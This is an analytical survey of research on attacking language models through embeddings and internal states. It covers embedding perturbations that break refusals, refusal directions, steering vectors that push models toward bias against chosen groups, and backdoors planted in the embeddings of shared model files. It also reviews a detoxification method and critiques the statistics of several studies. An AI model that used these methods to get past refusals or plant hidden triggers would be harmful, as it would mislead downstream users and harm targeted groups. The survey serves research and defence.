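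But refusal isn't the only difference between the lists. Most of the accepted words are pleasant, such as "gratitude", "wisdom" and "friendship", while nearly all the refused ones name crimes, weapons or violence, so the program may only have separated pleasant words from unpleasant ones. Six of the refused entries are also two-word phrases, compared with one of the accepted entries. A more convincing list would include words like "coffin" and "mousetrap", which name grim things that are harmless to make. It would also have been useful to include "cake" and "bike", which the researchers give as examples of accepted words but which aren't in the published list.

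The way the researchers chose the words weakens the evidence for a threshold. They selected words by hand based on the model's replies, so words that led to inconsistent replies were unlikely to be included. Leaving those words out may account for some of the gap between the groups. The researchers then used the same words to place the plane and to describe what happens on each side of it, so the finding that the model refused words far out on the refused side largely reflects how they selected the words. A fairer test would start with new words, calculate their distances from the plane, and only then check which ones the model refused.

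### From refusal to loss of meaning

*Embedding Poisoning* examined the effects of gradually changing an embedding. Four of its researchers also worked on the comparison of refused and accepted words, so it is not an independent check. The team gave the same Llama 2 model ten harmful requests, one from each category of the public JailbreakBench collection. They changed one randomly chosen number in the token embeddings by increasing amounts and read the replies.

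After small changes, the model kept refusing. After larger changes, some replies described the subject in general terms without giving instructions, some gave harmful information that didn't quite answer the question, and some complied fully. After still larger changes, the replies no longer addressed the request. For example, when asked about spreading disinformation during natural disasters, the model explained the meaning of the word "moral". Some replies broke down into repeated fragments.

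The researchers explain this by dividing each embedding into a "malicious component", which triggers the refusal, and a "semantic component", which carries the rest of the meaning. A moderate change would push the malicious component outside the range that safety training covers while leaving the meaning mostly intact.

The researchers' own results fit this explanation poorly. If the malicious component occupied only a few of the 4,096 numbers, changing one at random would usually miss it, yet the same three regions appeared for all ten numbers they tried, with varying widths. If the component were spread thinly across many numbers, the direction of the change should matter. Moving an embedding toward the harmful side of a plane should make the refusal firmer, and only moving it away should weaken it. The researchers found harmful replies in both directions, which they count in favour of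 their theory.

A simpler explanation is that almost any disturbance weakens refusal before it destroys comprehension. The model learned to refuse in later training, from much less text than it used to learn what words mean, so refusal may be less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. This is also a guess, and ten questions on one model from 2023 cannot test it properly.

Zhang and colleagues report an average success rate of 88.61% for their attack across five open-weight models. *Embedding Poisoning* reports an average of 96.43% across six for an attack that its designers imagined spreading through altered copies of models. These rates don't confirm the theories behind the attacks, because random noise that wasn't aimed at a harmful component also eventually drew a harmful reply to every request in tests by Dubey and colleagues.

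### A direction in the later layers

A word's entry in the embedding table is the same wherever the word occurs. "Kill" has one vector whether the user wants to kill a neighbour or a frozen computer program, so no threshold on that vector could make a model refuse the first request and answer the second. The model can distinguish the requests only after its layers have brought in information from the surrounding words, so the internal state after those layers is a more promising place to look for what sets off a refusal.

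In 2024, Arditi and colleagues computed the refusal direction that Ball and colleagues later used to study triggers. This direction is the model's average internal state on harmful instructions minus its average on harmless ones. For example, if the averages at some layer are (3, 1) for harmful instructions and (1, 1) for harmless ones, the difference is (2, 0), so the averages differ only in the first number.

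The researchers then removed this direction from the internal state of 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, and the models stopped refusing harmful instructions. When the researchers added the direction, the models refused harmless instructions. The second result is especially informative because many kinds of damage might stop a model from refusing, but general damage wouldn't make it refuse a harmless request. The comparison of refused and accepted words found a difference between two lists but didn't test it with an intervention like this.

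Later work suggests that a single direction is too simple to explain refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, summarises two results from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found that the directions controlling refusal form cones, in which mixing several basic directions in any positive proportions gives another direction that controls refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. They extracted a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's instruction and a refusal direction from the tokens that follow it. Some attacks suppressed the refusal while the model's internal state still represented the request as harmful.

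The separation between harmfulness and refusal matters for the 100 words because Zhang and colleagues labelled them by whether the model refused. Even if a classifier predicted those labels perfectly, it would be unclear whether it had detected harmfulness or refusal. The two could differ if the model refused a harmless word or answered a harmful one.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including those made because a request is unsafe, beyond the model's abilities, or too vague. Each kind had its own direction, and the safety-related ones were more alike than the others. Yet steering the model along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The researchers attribute this to a shared core of internal features, with other features shaping how the model words each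 kind of refusal. Some components of refusal remained after they removed a direction.

The model calculates every internal state from the input embeddings, so an attacker who changes an input vector can also shift the state along a refusal direction many layers later. The most transferable triggers did this in tests by Ball and colleagues. An embedding attack can therefore work even if no part of the embedding represents harmfulness.

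### Lowering toxicity through the embeddings

Small changes to embeddings might reduce toxicity as well as cause it. In *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) adjust a prompt's embeddings to make the continuation less toxic. They work with base models, which have no refusals to trigger, so their results concern abusive text and not whether a model complies with a request.

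They cannot calculate the gradient in the usual way. The model first picks actual words, and an outside classifier, Perspective API, then scores the text. The classifier returns a number but no information about how to change it. So the researchers estimate the gradient by trial. They add small random changes to the embeddings, generate a continuation for each, and see how the score moves. If X stands for the prompt's embeddings, Φ(X) for the toxicity score of the continuation, U₁ to U_N for the random changes and μ for their size, the estimate is the average over all N changes of

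[(Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)) / μ] × Uᵢ

The method weights each random change in proportion to how much it raised or lowered toxicity. Suppose a prompt had two numbers and its continuation scored 0.60 for toxicity. Raising the first number by 0.1 gives a score of 0.65, a rate of +0.5, and raising the second by 0.1 gives 0.58, a rate of −0.2. The average of the weighted changes is ½ × [0.5 × (1, 0) − 0.2 × (0, 1)] = (0.25, −0.10). To reduce toxicity, the method moves the opposite way, lowering the first number and raising the second. A step of length 0.1 should bring the score down to about 0.55.

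The method repeats this until the score drops below 0.5, which rarely takes more than a few steps. It limits how far the embeddings can turn away from the originals and does not change the model's weights.

The main test used 1,199 prompts from the most challenging part of RealToxicityPrompts. Each model generated three short continuations per prompt, and a prompt counted as toxic if any scored above 0.5. The table compares the method with several others on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters). DExperts and RAD change how the model picks its next word, and DeStein steers its internal states.

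| Method | Toxic prompts | Average highest toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 63.9% | 0.591 | 4.13 |
| DExperts | 56.2% | 0.527 | 4.18 |
| RAD, mildest setting shown | 12.0% | 0.209 | 5.50 |
| RAD, strongest setting shown | 4.6% | 0.134 | 7.21 |
| DeStein | 6.2% | 0.116 | 8.72 |
| Saglam and Kalogerias | 0.3% | 0.156 | 5.53 |

The test partly guarantees the fall from 63.9% to 0.3%, because the method keeps adjusting the embeddings until Perspective gives a score below 0.5. The researchers then use Perspective and the same threshold to decide which prompts are toxic. None of the competing methods had access to Perspective. DeStein and the strongest version of RAD both had better average scores than this method, though their text was less fluent.

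To address this, Saglam and Kalogerias rescored the continuations with Detoxify and compared their method with whichever version of RAD had the closest perplexity. The average highest toxicity score was 0.091 for their method and 0.237 for RAD on Qwen3-4B, 0.123 and 0.127 on Llama 3.1-8B, and 0.114 and 0.121 on GPT-2 Large. Their method scored lower on all three models, but its advantage nearly disappeared on Llama and GPT-2. This check is still not fully independent, because Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's data.

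Another test used sampling settings that allow much more variety, with 25 continuations per prompt. Without intervention, GPT-2 Large produced at least one toxic continuation for 99.1% of prompts. With the method, it produced none, though perplexity rose from 7.66 to 13.98. In this test, the method averaged the toxicity of eight continuations at each trial. An average below 0.5 doesn't prevent an individual continuation from scoring higher, so zero toxic results in almost 30,000 continuations is surprising. It would be worth repeating the test with fresh continuations and a different classifier.

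In every case, rounding the adjusted embeddings to the nearest tokens gave back the original prompt exactly, as it did in the refusal tests by Li and colleagues. The wording of a prompt therefore doesn't fully determine how toxic the continuation is.

This shows that embeddings influence toxicity, but not which part of them does so. The method estimates a new direction for each prompt and after every step, so a change that helps with one prompt may do nothing for another. Saglam and Kalogerias call the result nearly optimal for steering through embeddings, but that depends on the toxicity score varying smoothly with the vectors, which they acknowledge they cannot verify.

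For a developer, the main drawback is speed. On Llama 3.1-8B, the adjustment took an average of nine seconds per prompt, compared with one second for RAD, although half the prompts took no more than 3.25 seconds. The method also needs a toxicity classifier while the model runs, and Perspective closes at the end of 2026. Any classifier that returns a numerical score could replace it, but that classifier's mistakes would affect the model's output. If it gives high scores to harmless mentions of a minority, the method will steer the model away from mentioning that minority.

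Saglam and Kalogerias acknowledge that someone could reverse the procedure to make text more toxic. They see little value in this for an attacker, because they tested base models, which simply continue text. That reasoning may not apply to chat models, whose developers trained them to avoid abuse.

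## Steering a model toward a chosen bias

Someone who wants toxic text can score each reply by itself, as Saglam and Kalogerias did with Perspective. A biased reply can be polite and fluent, and the bias appears only when the reply is compared with how the model treats another group. An attacker who wants the model to favour one group therefore needs an objective that compares at least two groups, and a filter that checks single replies for abuse will miss the bias.

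Language models also seem to be worse at detecting bias when the text doesn't sound hostile. Liu and Chu (2025), in *Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?*, asked 12 models to label scenarios as biased or unbiased. In some scenarios, someone answered a question from BBQ with a guess about one group, although the stated facts did not settle the answer. In every BBQ category of bias, the models on average missed the bias more often when the question was harmless, such as who was teaching someone to use a phone, than when it was unflattering, such as who was uncomfortable using one.

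### Triggers for two groups at once

Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Controllable Biases in Language Generation*, adapted the trigger search of Wallace and colleagues to treat two groups differently. They wanted a single trigger that would make GPT-2 write unfavourably about one group and favourably about another. As targets they used 302 phrases labelled by regard, the attitude a text expresses toward a person. The prompts were openings such as "The woman was described as". For groups A and B, the search looks for the trigger that maximises

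α × [F(negative, A) + F(positive, B)] − β × [F(positive, A) + F(negative, B)]

F(negative, A) is the total log-probability of the negative phrases after prompts about group A, when the trigger precedes the prompt. The other terms are defined the same way, and α and β are weights. The search improves the trigger one token at a time, as in the 2019 attack.

If the model gives an unfavourable phrase a probability of 4% and a favourable one 2% for both groups, the score with equal weights is ln 0.04 + ln 0.02 − ln 0.02 − ln 0.04 = 0. A trigger that doubled the probability of the unfavourable phrase for both groups would still score zero, because the two changes cancel. If a trigger instead changes the probabilities of the unfavourable and favourable phrases to 8% and 1% for group A, and to 2% and 4% for group B, the score is ln(0.08 × 0.04) − ln(0.01 × 0.02) = ln 16, or about 2.8. The objective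 therefore rewards a difference between the groups, whereas the 2019 objective rewarded racist text in general.

The researchers tested the triggers on the smallest GPT-2 with three pairs of groups: men and women, Black and White people, and gay and straight people. They generated 1,000 texts for each group under each condition. For all three pairs, some triggers widened the difference in regard that GPT-2 already showed, and others reversed it. It was harder to bias the model against White people than against Black people, and this imbalance was larger than the one between straight and gay people.

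The classifier that labelled the texts was right on 80% of its test examples, so the researchers also hired people to rate a sample. The average human ratings for each group and condition correlated with the classifier's at 0.69, which is reasonable but leaves room for error. The raters also scored grammar out of 5, and every average was between 4.7 and 5.0, so the text was fluent even when it followed a gibberish trigger.

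Some of the effect came from changing the topic. A trigger meant to favour White people over Black people moved the text toward international relations. "Diplomat" then became common in texts about White people, while words for terrorists and criminals were common in texts about Black people. The search had apparently found a topic on which GPT-2 already wrote about the two groups differently.

Sheng and colleagues also used the search for the opposite purpose, to even out regard between two groups. They rewarded neutral and positive phrases for both groups and penalised negative ones. This objective doesn't include the difference between the groups, so a trigger could score well by improving the text about one group much more than the other. The gap in negative regard still shrank for all three pairs on GPT-2. One of these triggers moved the text toward photography and nature, which left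 less room for unflattering descriptions of anyone.

The method also worked on DialoGPT, a chatbot based on GPT-2. The researchers asked it what people with various first names were known for. Adding a trigger raised the average regard score from 0.30 to 0.53 for common Black names and from 0.37 to 0.52 for common White names. Results were similar for names that the search had not used, with the gap between the two groups falling from 0.08 to 0.02.

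The original gap of 0.07 is less certain than the paper suggests. The researchers divided the names at random 100 times, and the gaps between the random halves had a standard deviation of 0.03. The original gap is a little over two standard deviations, which chance would produce about one time in 40. They report a figure of 22.7, ten times as large, apparently because they divided the standard deviation by the square root of 100. That gives the uncertainty in the average random gap, but the comparison requires the spread of the individual gaps. With the same correction, the gap of 0.04 between female and male names could easily be chance.

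### Plain instructions and learned prompts

An attacker may not need gradients. In *Understanding Large Language Model Vulnerabilities to Social Bias Attacks*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of ordinary instruction with optimised triggers. Prefix injection tells the model to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase, and refusal suppression forbids apologies, disclaimers and other wording typical of a refusal. The third method, which they call a learned attack prompt, adds a trigger found with the search method of Zou and colleagues. Zhao, Fang and colleagues used 25 requests to find each trigger and tested every method on 100 others for each type of bias.

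GPT-4 judged whether each reply was biased. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of biased replies without an attack, followed by the percentages under prefix injection, refusal suppression and a learned prompt.

| Model | Race | Gender | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4 → 11 / 10 / 9 | 18 → 25 / 26 / 22 | 11 → 13 / 12 / 21 |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 23 → 33 / 33 / 39 | 32 → 40 / 38 / 46 | 16 → 27 / 26 / 66 |
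| Vicuna-7B | 33 → 40 / 52 / 37 | 40 → 54 / 55 / 63 | 42 → 69 / 68 / 52 |
| Mistral-7B | 29 → 53 / 51 / 33 | 42 → 48 / 48 / 52 | 38 → 58 / 57 / 53 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 55 → 57 / 85 / 88 | 58 → 69 / 78 / 83 | 63 → 83 / 90 / 89 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3 → 5 / 6 / 10 | 14 → 21 / 18 / 19 | 0 → 3 / 7 / 6 |
| GPT-4 | 0 → 2 / 0 / 3 | 7 → 9 / 14 / 11 | 0 → 1 / 2 / 4 |

The plain instructions often worked as well as the optimised prompts. The optimised prompts did much better in a few cases, such as Falcon on religion, and worse in others, such as Mistral on race. All of these models are older ones. For the most resistant of them, a rise of a few points on 100 requests could be due to chance.

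Averaged over the seven models and three methods in the table, the attacks increased bias most for religion, by about 14 points, compared with about 10 each for race and gender. Zhao and colleagues conclude instead that the models are most vulnerable to gender bias. Gender did have the highest rate under attack for several models, but its rate was usually high before the attack too.

Most of the requests invited bias, for example with a question that assumes a gender stereotype. A biased reply therefore often meant that the model had followed the request, so it is weak evidence of how the model would treat the same groups without one. Removing a refusal did not always produce bias, though. On race, prefix injection raised the share of GPT-4 replies without refusal phrases from 35% to 77%, but the share judged biased rose only from 0% to 2%. The model could accept a request to compare two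 races and still not generalise about either.

Human raters did not always see the increases that the judge reported. For Llama 2, the judge's rate for gender bias rose from 18% to between 22% and 26% under attack, while the human rate fell from 31% to between 18% and 21%. It is unclear which version of Llama 2 the raters saw, because the human results are labeled as the 13-billion-parameter version, but the judge's scores beside them match those of the 7-billion version. The researchers found no statistically significant differences between the judge and the raters and concluded that the two were comparable. With so few averages to compare, their test could easily miss a real disagreement.

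A prompt learned on one type of bias sometimes increased another type and sometimes reduced it. A prompt learned on gender requests raised Falcon's rate on race from 23% to 31%, but lowered Mistral's from 29% to 9%. On GPT-4, a prompt learned on all three types at once worked better than the single-type prompts, with rates of 15% for race, 22% for gender and 11% for religion. The same approach made Llama-2-7B-Chat less biased than it was with no attack, because the model refused most of the requests.

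The attacks on Llama 2 also undid only a small part of the effect of its chat training. Before Meta trained it to chat, the base model gave biased replies to 59% of race requests, 44% of gender requests and 49% of religion requests with no attack. None of the attacks in the table raised the chat model's rate above 26%. Short reminders in the prompt to ignore suspicious instructions gave some further protection. For Vicuna on religion, a reminder cut the rate of biased replies from 68% to 39% under refusal suppression, but only from 52% to 46% under a learned prompt.

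Liu and Chu instead attacked the model's ability to recognise bias. They put an adversarial system prompt, an instruction that precedes the user's text, before their labelling task. A general version was meant to free the model from its content rules, and a targeted version added an instruction to be biased against particular groups. An attack succeeded if it changed the model's label for a scenario from a correct "biased" to "unbiased".

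| Model | Biased scenarios missed with no attack | Success of general prompt | Success of targeted prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.9% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.2% | 0.7% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.0% | 9.6% | 2.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.4% | 7.4% | 22.1% |

The largest model in each family was the most vulnerable to the targeted prompt. Llama-3.1-8B was less vulnerable than the larger Llama-3.1 model mainly because it refused to answer 51% of the time. Results varied less between datasets than between models. For Llama-3.1-70B, the targeted prompt succeeded on 20.8% of scenarios from BBQ and 23.8% of those based on CrowS-Pairs, a collection of sentences about stereotypes. Some labels might have changed on a second run even without an attack, which would inflate the lower rates.

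This experiment doesn't show that the models would write biased text. A model could follow an instruction to excuse bias and still answer questions about the same groups fairly, or ignore the instruction and answer them unfairly. The result matters more for people who use a language model as a judge, because someone who controls the judge's system prompt could make it overlook bias in another model.

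### Adding a vector to the internal state

Triggers and instructions affect the internal state indirectly, through the embeddings of their tokens. Someone who controls the running model can skip that step and change the state after a later layer, which is called activation steering. To favour group A over group B, they record the internal states for matching answers that name each group, and average the differences:

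v = average of (state for an answer naming A − state for the matching answer naming B)

While the model runs, they add a multiple of this vector:

new state = old state + α × v

Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction with the same kind of subtraction. The method doesn't need gradients and doesn't change the user's prompt or the model's weights.

In the toy model, the state after "the soup was" is (0.6, 0.8), and "good" has a probability of 56.4%. Suppose two unfavourable reviews have the states (0.1, 0.9) and (0.4, 0.5), and the matching favourable reviews have the states (0.5, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.5). Subtracting each favourable state from its unfavourable match gives (−0.4, 0.2) and (−0.2, 0.0), so their average, v, is (−0.3, 0.1). Adding v once to the original state gives (0.3, 0.9), which makes "good" and "awful" equally likely, at 37.5% each. Adding it twice gives (0.0, 1.0),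 which swaps their original probabilities, so "awful" has 56.4% and "good" has 20.7%.

Adding the vector 20 times would make "awful" almost certain after this sentence or any other that produces a similar state, because the added vector would outweigh everything the model had computed from the prompt. In a real model, adding too large a vector usually produces broken text, so an attacker has to find a size that changes the answer without damaging the writing.

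### An early steering attack on chat models

In *Trojan Activation Attack*, Wang and Shu (2024) used steering against Llama 2 and Vicuna, two families of chat models from 2023. They ran the same prompts through the chat model and a model without safety training. Their vector was the average difference between the two models' internal states for their answers, rather than a difference between two social groups. They added it at a middle layer, where the two models' states differed most.

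The toxicity test used 700 prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of sentences about 13 minority groups. With free-form prompts, the share of toxic replies rose from 2.7% to 83.0% for Llama 2 and from 35.3% to 94.4% for Vicuna. When the prompt offered two replies to choose from, Llama 2's rate rose from 7.7% to 93.0%, but Vicuna's rose only from 12.9% to 20.6%.

These figures mostly measure refusal. Llama 2's refusal rate on the free-form prompts fell from 97.3% to 17.0%, and both before and after the attack, the refusal rate and the toxic share add up to exactly 100%. In the other conditions, they add up to between 96% and 99%. The classifier therefore flagged nearly every reply that wasn't a refusal. Those replies may all have been abusive, or the classifier may have reacted to the subject or to wording repeated from the prompt. The test is good evidence that the attack stopped most refusals,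 but weaker evidence of how abusive the replies were.

The attack reduced refusals more for some groups than for others, even though its vector contained no instruction about any group. Llama 2 refused all the prompts about Asian people before the attack and none under it. For prompts about Latino people, refusals fell from 92% to 38%. Wang and Shu suggest that uneven training data may be responsible.

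To test for bias, Wang and Shu used 600 prompts from BOLD and a program that scores sentiment from −1 to 1. With free-form prompts, average sentiment fell from 0.669 to 0.232 for Llama 2 and from 0.331 to 0.168 for Vicuna. When the prompt offered a choice, average sentiment barely changed for Llama 2 (0.693 to 0.684) and rose for Vicuna (0.074 to 0.140). But an average over all groups doesn't measure bias, because it would also fall if the model's text became more negative by the same amount for every group.

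The scores for individual groups are more informative, but they differ between models. With free-form prompts, the gap between the religions with the highest and lowest sentiment rose from 0.21 to 0.41 for Llama 2 but fell from 0.35 to 0.20 for Vicuna. Without the attack, Vicuna refused 46.6% of the free-form BOLD prompts, most of which were harmless, so its baseline sentiment scores partly reflected the tone of its apologies, which complicates the comparison. The attack made the models' outputs less positive but did not consistently make them more biased.

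### Steering a model that revises its answer

All the models above write one token at a time and can't change a token once they have written it. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks. At each step it predicts a token for every remaining blank, keeps some of the predictions, and predicts the rest again at the next step. An attacker who can read the model's probabilities can therefore follow the answer as it forms and adjust the attack before the answer is final.

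Hashmi and colleagues used a steering vector in their October 2026 attack on LLaDA-8B-Instruct, an open-weight diffusion model. They assumed an attacker inside the serving software who can read internal states, add vectors to them and see the probabilities of possible answers, but cannot compute gradients or change the weights. To find the vector, they completed each held-out BBQ question twice, once with the targeted group's name and once with the other group's, and averaged the differences between the internal states. Each attack took about 40 minutes to prepare and run on one graphics processor.

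The direction of the push stays the same, but its strength changes. After each step, the attacker's program measures the probability of the desired answer. It pushes harder if the probability is too low and less hard as the probability approaches the target. The program also takes earlier shortfalls into account, because if it responded only to the current one, the push would weaken as the probability rose, and the probability could settle below the target.

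The researchers explain the benefit with a simple model of how the probability p changes from one step to the next:

new p = γ × old p + b × strength + d

γ is how much of the old probability carries over, b is how sensitive the question is to the push, and d is the pull of the model's original answer. If the strength is constant, p settles at (b × strength + d) / (1 − γ). If the attacker wants a probability of 0.70 on two questions with γ = 0.5 and d = 0.05, a question with b = 0.10 needs a strength of 3, and one with b = 0.05 needs 6. A constant strength of 3 would leave the less sensitive question at 0.40, while 6 might ruin the answer to the other. With feedback, the attacker can find a suitable strength for each question without knowing b or d in advance.

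The main test used 400 BBQ questions that mention a Black person and someone from another group. The questions were ambiguous, so the correct reply was always to abstain.

| Condition | Named targeted group | Named other group | Abstained | Invalid | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 12.8% | 11.0% | 76.3% | 0.0% | 1.8 |
| Best single strength | 34.8% | 30.3% | 32.6% | 2.3% | 4.6 |
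| Single strength, same average as feedback | 22.2% | 18.7% | 38.3% | 20.8% | 3.5 |
| Separate fixed strength for each question | 35.2% | 26.8% | 24.5% | 13.4% | 8.4 |
| Feedback | 30.4% | 13.8% | 48.1% | 7.8% | 16.7 |

The best single strength made the model name the targeted group more often than feedback did. But it also made the model name the other group almost as often, so most of its effect was to stop the model from abstaining. Feedback mainly increased how often the model named the targeted group.

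The last two rows give the best evidence that the adjustments themselves matter. For each question, the researchers took the average strength used with feedback and applied it as a constant. Although this control drew on information from the completed feedback runs, it produced only half the gap and more invalid replies. The main result was also stable. The gap was 16.2 points after excluding the 100 of 400 questions that the researchers had used to choose their settings, and it also averaged 16.2 points across three further samples of questions.

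On SocialStigmaQA, the test about people with stigmatised conditions or identities, feedback raised the share of stigmatising answers from 17.6% to 58.1%. Under the strict rule for reading answers, 17.4% of the replies were invalid, but a more lenient rule reduced this to 1.4%. The best fixed strength produced 52.4% stigmatising answers and left more answers of the opposite kind (34.1%, compared with 18.6% under feedback), so the gap between the two kinds was 18.3 points with the fixed strength and 39.5 with feedback.

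### Where feedback helped and where it didn't

The attack worked for only some target groups. The gap rose from −0.2 to 22.3 points when the target was Arab people, and from −5.5 to 31.8 when it was older people. For older people, an attack with a fixed strength produced a gap of 30.8 points when the researchers also accepted answers in ordinary prose, so feedback had little advantage for that group. More than 15% of the replies were invalid when the targets were Asian, Latino or White people, and the researchers counted those attacks as failures.

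Feedback was no better than simpler steering on two other diffusion models. On Dream-7B, the gap rose from 3.3 to 7.5 points with feedback and to 6.7 with an older steering method, a difference too small to be reliable. On LLaDA-MoE, the gap was 25.6 points with a fixed strength and 23.3 with feedback. According to the researchers, feedback helps when questions need very different strengths, and one strength happened to suit nearly every question on LLaDA-MoE.

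The attack on the main BBQ test worked far better when the targeted group was option A. The researchers had built the vector from the names of the groups instead of the answer letters to avoid favouring a letter. But the program measured its progress by the probability of a letter, so the vector may partly favour the letter A rather than the group. The gap also measures only how often the model names a group. Whether that harms the group depends on the question, which might ask who the thief is or who the expert is.

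The researchers' program used the benchmark's labels to identify which letter stood for the targeted group in each question. Someone attacking a live service would have to work that out for every question a user asked. If the user wanted a paragraph instead of a letter, the program would have no single token whose probability it could follow. Hashmi and colleagues did not test such free-form answers, so their experiment does not cover uses such as an employer asking a model to summarise job applications.

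A model's provider could use the same method to reduce bias, by having the program push the probability of naming the group toward zero. On the main BBQ test, this produced a gap of 0.2 points with 1.8% invalid replies, compared with a gap of 2.2 points when steering at a fixed strength of the same average size. However, the model's gap was only 1.8 points before steering, so there was almost no bias to remove. A more useful test would start with a model that strongly favours one group and check whether the correction shifts the bias onto another group.

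## Manipulated embeddings in shared model files

The steering attacks described so far require control of a model while it runs. An attacker without that control can publish an altered model file for other people to run. People would soon stop using a model that always produced toxic or biased text, so the attacker usually wants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains something the attacker chose.

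Researchers call the input that activates a backdoor a trigger, the same word they use for token sequences found by gradient search. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) note in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* that Wallace and colleagues searched for a trigger that worked on an unmodified model, whereas someone who builds a backdoor picks the trigger and changes the model to respond to it. A backdoor trigger can therefore be an ordinary word.

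Many people download models from strangers, often because these copies need less memory or don't require the developer's permission. In March 2024, Meta's own copy of a Llama 2 chat model had about 1.4 million downloads, and a compressed copy from a single user had about 248,000, according to *SOS! Soft Prompt Attack Against Open-Source Large Language Models* (Yang, Backes and colleagues, 2024).

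### Tables, vectors and code

An attacker can overwrite one row of the embedding table, the row for the trigger. Any text without that token then goes through exactly the same calculation as before. In the toy model, changing the vector for "soup" has no effect on a sentence that doesn't mention soup. (Some real models also use the embedding table as their output vectors. In those models, a changed row also alters how likely the model is to write that token.)

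A soft prompt is a set of optimised input vectors that can be shared as a small file and used with an unmodified model, for example to improve its summaries. The vectors accompany every request, so any hidden behaviour has to depend on the rest of the input. Nobody can inspect the vectors by reading them, because they don't correspond to any text. Schwinn and colleagues did not optimise their universal vectors for a useful task, so those vectors are a poor test of whether a soft prompt could perform its advertised task and also hide a backdoor.

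Code that runs with the model can change the embedding vectors after the lookup, leaving every stored number as the developer published it. Zhang and colleagues describe their attack this way, with code that acts only on inputs that meet a preset condition. The victim has to run the attacker's program as well as load a file of numbers. Since that program could simply replace the model's reply, it is unclear why the attacker would alter embeddings instead.

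### Early results on text classifiers

Kurita and colleagues worked with BERT, a Google model from 2018 that developers adapt to a task by training it further on labelled examples. In their scenario, the victim downloads an altered BERT and trains it without knowing about the backdoor, so the backdoor has to survive that training. They changed weights throughout the model, including the embeddings of the triggers, which were rare two-letter strings.

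In *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) changed only the embedding of a single word in BERT. They also showed that the attacker doesn't need data from the victim's task, because general text from Wikipedia was enough to find the new embedding.

The table gives the share of texts containing the trigger that the classifier wrongly put in the attacker's chosen category, and the classifier's score on ordinary texts. That score is accuracy, except for toxicity and spam, where it is macro F1, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms in each category. Kurita and colleagues tested models after the victim had trained them on data the attacker also had, while Yang, Li and colleagues tested models that the victim uses as they are.

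| Study | Task | Wrongly categorised, clean model | Wrongly categorised, altered model | Score on ordinary texts, clean → altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurita and colleagues | Sentiment of short film reviews | 4.2% | 100% | 92.9 → 92.3 |
| Kurita and colleagues | Toxicity detection | 7.3% | 100% | 80.2 → 79.3 |
| Kurita and colleagues | Spam detection | 0.4% | 57.8% | 99.0 → 98.8 |
| Yang, Li and colleagues | Sentiment of short film reviews | 9.0% | 100% | 92.55 → 92.55 |
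| Yang, Li and colleagues | Sentiment of long film reviews | 8.6% | 98.6% | 93.58 → 93.57 |
| Yang, Li and colleagues | Sentiment of product reviews | 2.9% | 99.9% | 97.03 → 97.00 |
| Yang, Li and colleagues | Whether two questions mean the same | 0.1% | 100% | 91.41 → 91.38 |

Changing one embedding caused almost no loss of accuracy in ordinary use. Accuracy on product reviews fell by 0.03 percentage points, or about 120 of 400,000 reviews, perhaps because those 120 already contained the trigger. When the researchers instead retrained the whole model on the same unrelated text, its accuracy on short film reviews fell to 62.4%.

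Spam detection was the hardest task to attack. Kurita and colleagues suggest that a few planted words cannot outweigh the obvious signs of spam in these e-mails, such as repeated mentions of get-rich-quick schemes.

In the toxicity test, the altered classifier labeled abusive text as harmless whenever it contained triggers. Someone could use this attack to get abuse past a forum's filter. It could also spoil research on toxic text, because laboratories download many of the classifiers they use to score replies. But the classifier only labels text, so the test does not show whether an attack could make a model produce abuse.

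The researchers also used the names of five technology companies as triggers, and the model classified every negative review that mentioned one as positive. Reviewers would type these names themselves, so an attacker wouldn't have to insert them.

### Surviving the victim's own training

Further training changes a token's embedding only if the token appears in the training text. A rare trigger probably won't appear there, so its embedding stays as the attacker left it. In four tests by Yang, Li and colleagues, the backdoor still worked on at least 98% of texts after training on clean reviews.

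Fine-tuning does change the layers above the embeddings, though, which can weaken a backdoor. When Kurita and colleagues simulated a victim who trained with larger steps and smaller batches, the attack's success rate on film reviews fell from 100% to 63%, or to between 50% and 56% if the attacker had only reviews from another source. The success rate on toxicity detection was between 82% and 100%. Replacing the triggers' embeddings without poisoning the other weights worked on only 30% to 39% of film reviews in the same conditions. Yang, Li and colleagues got much better results by changing a single embedding, but they optimised that embedding for the attack, and their victim trained less aggressively.

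Long texts also weaken the effect. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) reports that backdoors worked less well on long film reviews unless the triggers appeared about every ten words, which a reader would notice. The same paper argues that victims could easily detect or erase weights poisoned by earlier methods.

### Why generating text is harder

A classifier like these has only a few possible answers, and the attacker wants the same one every time, so the trigger only has to outweigh the rest of the text. A model that generates text has to produce many tokens in a row, and a convincing reply also has to fit the user's question. If an attack gives each token of a 20-token sentence a 95% chance of being the one the attacker wants, the whole sentence will appear only about 36% of the time.

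Success is also harder to define for chatbots, because whether a written reply is abusive or biased is much less clear-cut than whether a classifier's label is the one the attacker wanted. The near-perfect success rates for classifiers therefore can't be assumed to apply to chatbots.

### Backdoors in models that generate text

Changed embeddings can still control whole replies. Yang, Backes and colleagues altered the embeddings of chosen trigger tokens in Vicuna, Llama 2 and Mistral, leaving all other weights unchanged. Using only ten examples for optimisation, they made Vicuna-7B reply with the exact sentence they had chosen to 999 of 1,000 prompts containing the trigger. In other tests with triggers, Llama 2 answered 99 of 100 questions in the style of a pirate, and Vicuna-7B refused only 4 of 100 harmful questions.

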